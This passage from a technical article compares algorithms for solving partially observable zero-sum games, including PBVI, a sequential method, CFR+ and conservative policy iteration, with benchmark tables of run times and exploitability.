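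In short games, the older methods are often faster. The 2025 version was faster in recycling with three or four steps. CFR+ was faster than the sequential method in the broadcast game with three or four steps, in competitive tiger with three, and in Kuhn poker, where it took 0.01 seconds compared with 0.2. All the methods that ran on Kuhn poker found a value of 0.055, which matches Kuhn's $\tfrac1{18}$.

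Escudie and colleagues write that the sequential method is no more exploitable than the 2025 version on any benchmark at the longest horizons. Competitive tiger is an exception. With four, five and seven steps, the sequential method was faster but slightly more exploitable, and with ten steps the 2025 version ran out of time.

The comparison also omits the pursuit-evasion games from the 2025 paper, where PBVI performed worst. In one of these games, which had only four steps, the three variants tested in that paper produced strategies with exploitabilities of 95, 9 and 6.

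### Conservative policy iteration

The October 2026 paper on conservative policy iteration takes a different route. PBVI tries to approximate the value over a large space of occupancy states, including many that good players would never reach. The new method keeps one current strategy for each player and improves both where their play leads. Each round works as follows:

1. The planner follows the two current strategies forwards from the start and records the occupancy states they produce.
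2. Working backwards, it solves a linear program for each player at each of these states. The program finds the decision rule with the best guarantee, assuming that the player keeps its current rules for later steps and the opponent replies as well as possible.
3. It mixes the new rule into the current one with a small weight, and adds some random exploration.

The small weight makes the method conservative. Both strategies change at all steps at once, so a large change at one step could undo an improvement at another. Exploration gives every action a positive probability. Without it, some histories would have probability 0, and the planner would stop learning what to do after them.

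Each linear program works with the vectors for one strategy instead of a growing collection of bundles. Escudie and colleagues prove that the strategies converge to equilibrium with probability 1 if the updates are exact, exploration covers enough of the game, and the weights shrink at a suitable rate. They add that convergence can be slow.

The next table uses the same format, except that the times include the cost of measuring exploitability.

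| Game and number of steps | Conservative policy iteration | 2025 PBVI | CFR+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broadcast, 10 | 100 (0.01) | 637 (0.01) | 380 (0.02) |
| Broadcast, 100 | 1,920 (0.03) | timeout | 10,042 (0.2) |
| Repeated matching pennies, 50 | 217 (0.00) | timeout | 718 (0.03) |
| Recycling, 10 | 505 (0.07) | 3,232 (0.06) | 1,249 (0.15) |
| Recycling, 100 | 4,180 (0.68) | timeout | 13,087 (2) |
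| Adversarial tiger, 10 | 824 (0.24) | 956 (0.18) | 3,901 (0.3) |

The method can handle games of 100 steps, but its accuracy varies. The exploitability is about 3 per cent of the value in the broadcast game and about 14 per cent in recycling. PBVI found less exploitable strategies in both adversarial tiger and recycling with seven and ten steps. Escudie and colleagues suggest that adversarial tiger suits methods that cover more of the occupancy space.

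CFR+ no longer runs out of memory in these tests, because this version groups private histories that are equivalent in probability. The earlier comparison used an implementation of CFR+ described there as naive, so the advantage over CFR+ came partly from how CFR+ was programmed. Pruning matters just as much for the other methods. Without it, conservative policy iteration took 2,082 seconds instead of 82 on adversarial tiger with five steps, and PBVI took 3,237 instead of 141.

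Escudie and colleagues did not test conservative policy iteration against the sequential method. In the two papers' results for ten steps, the sequential method did better in adversarial tiger (287 seconds and an exploitability of 0.02, against 824 seconds and 0.24), while conservative policy iteration did better in the broadcast game (100 seconds and 0.01, against 1,377 seconds and 0.05). This comparison is rough, because the same method's results differ between the papers. The 2025 method's result for adversarial tiger with ten steps is 7,648 seconds and 0.05 in one, but 956 seconds and 0.18 in the other.
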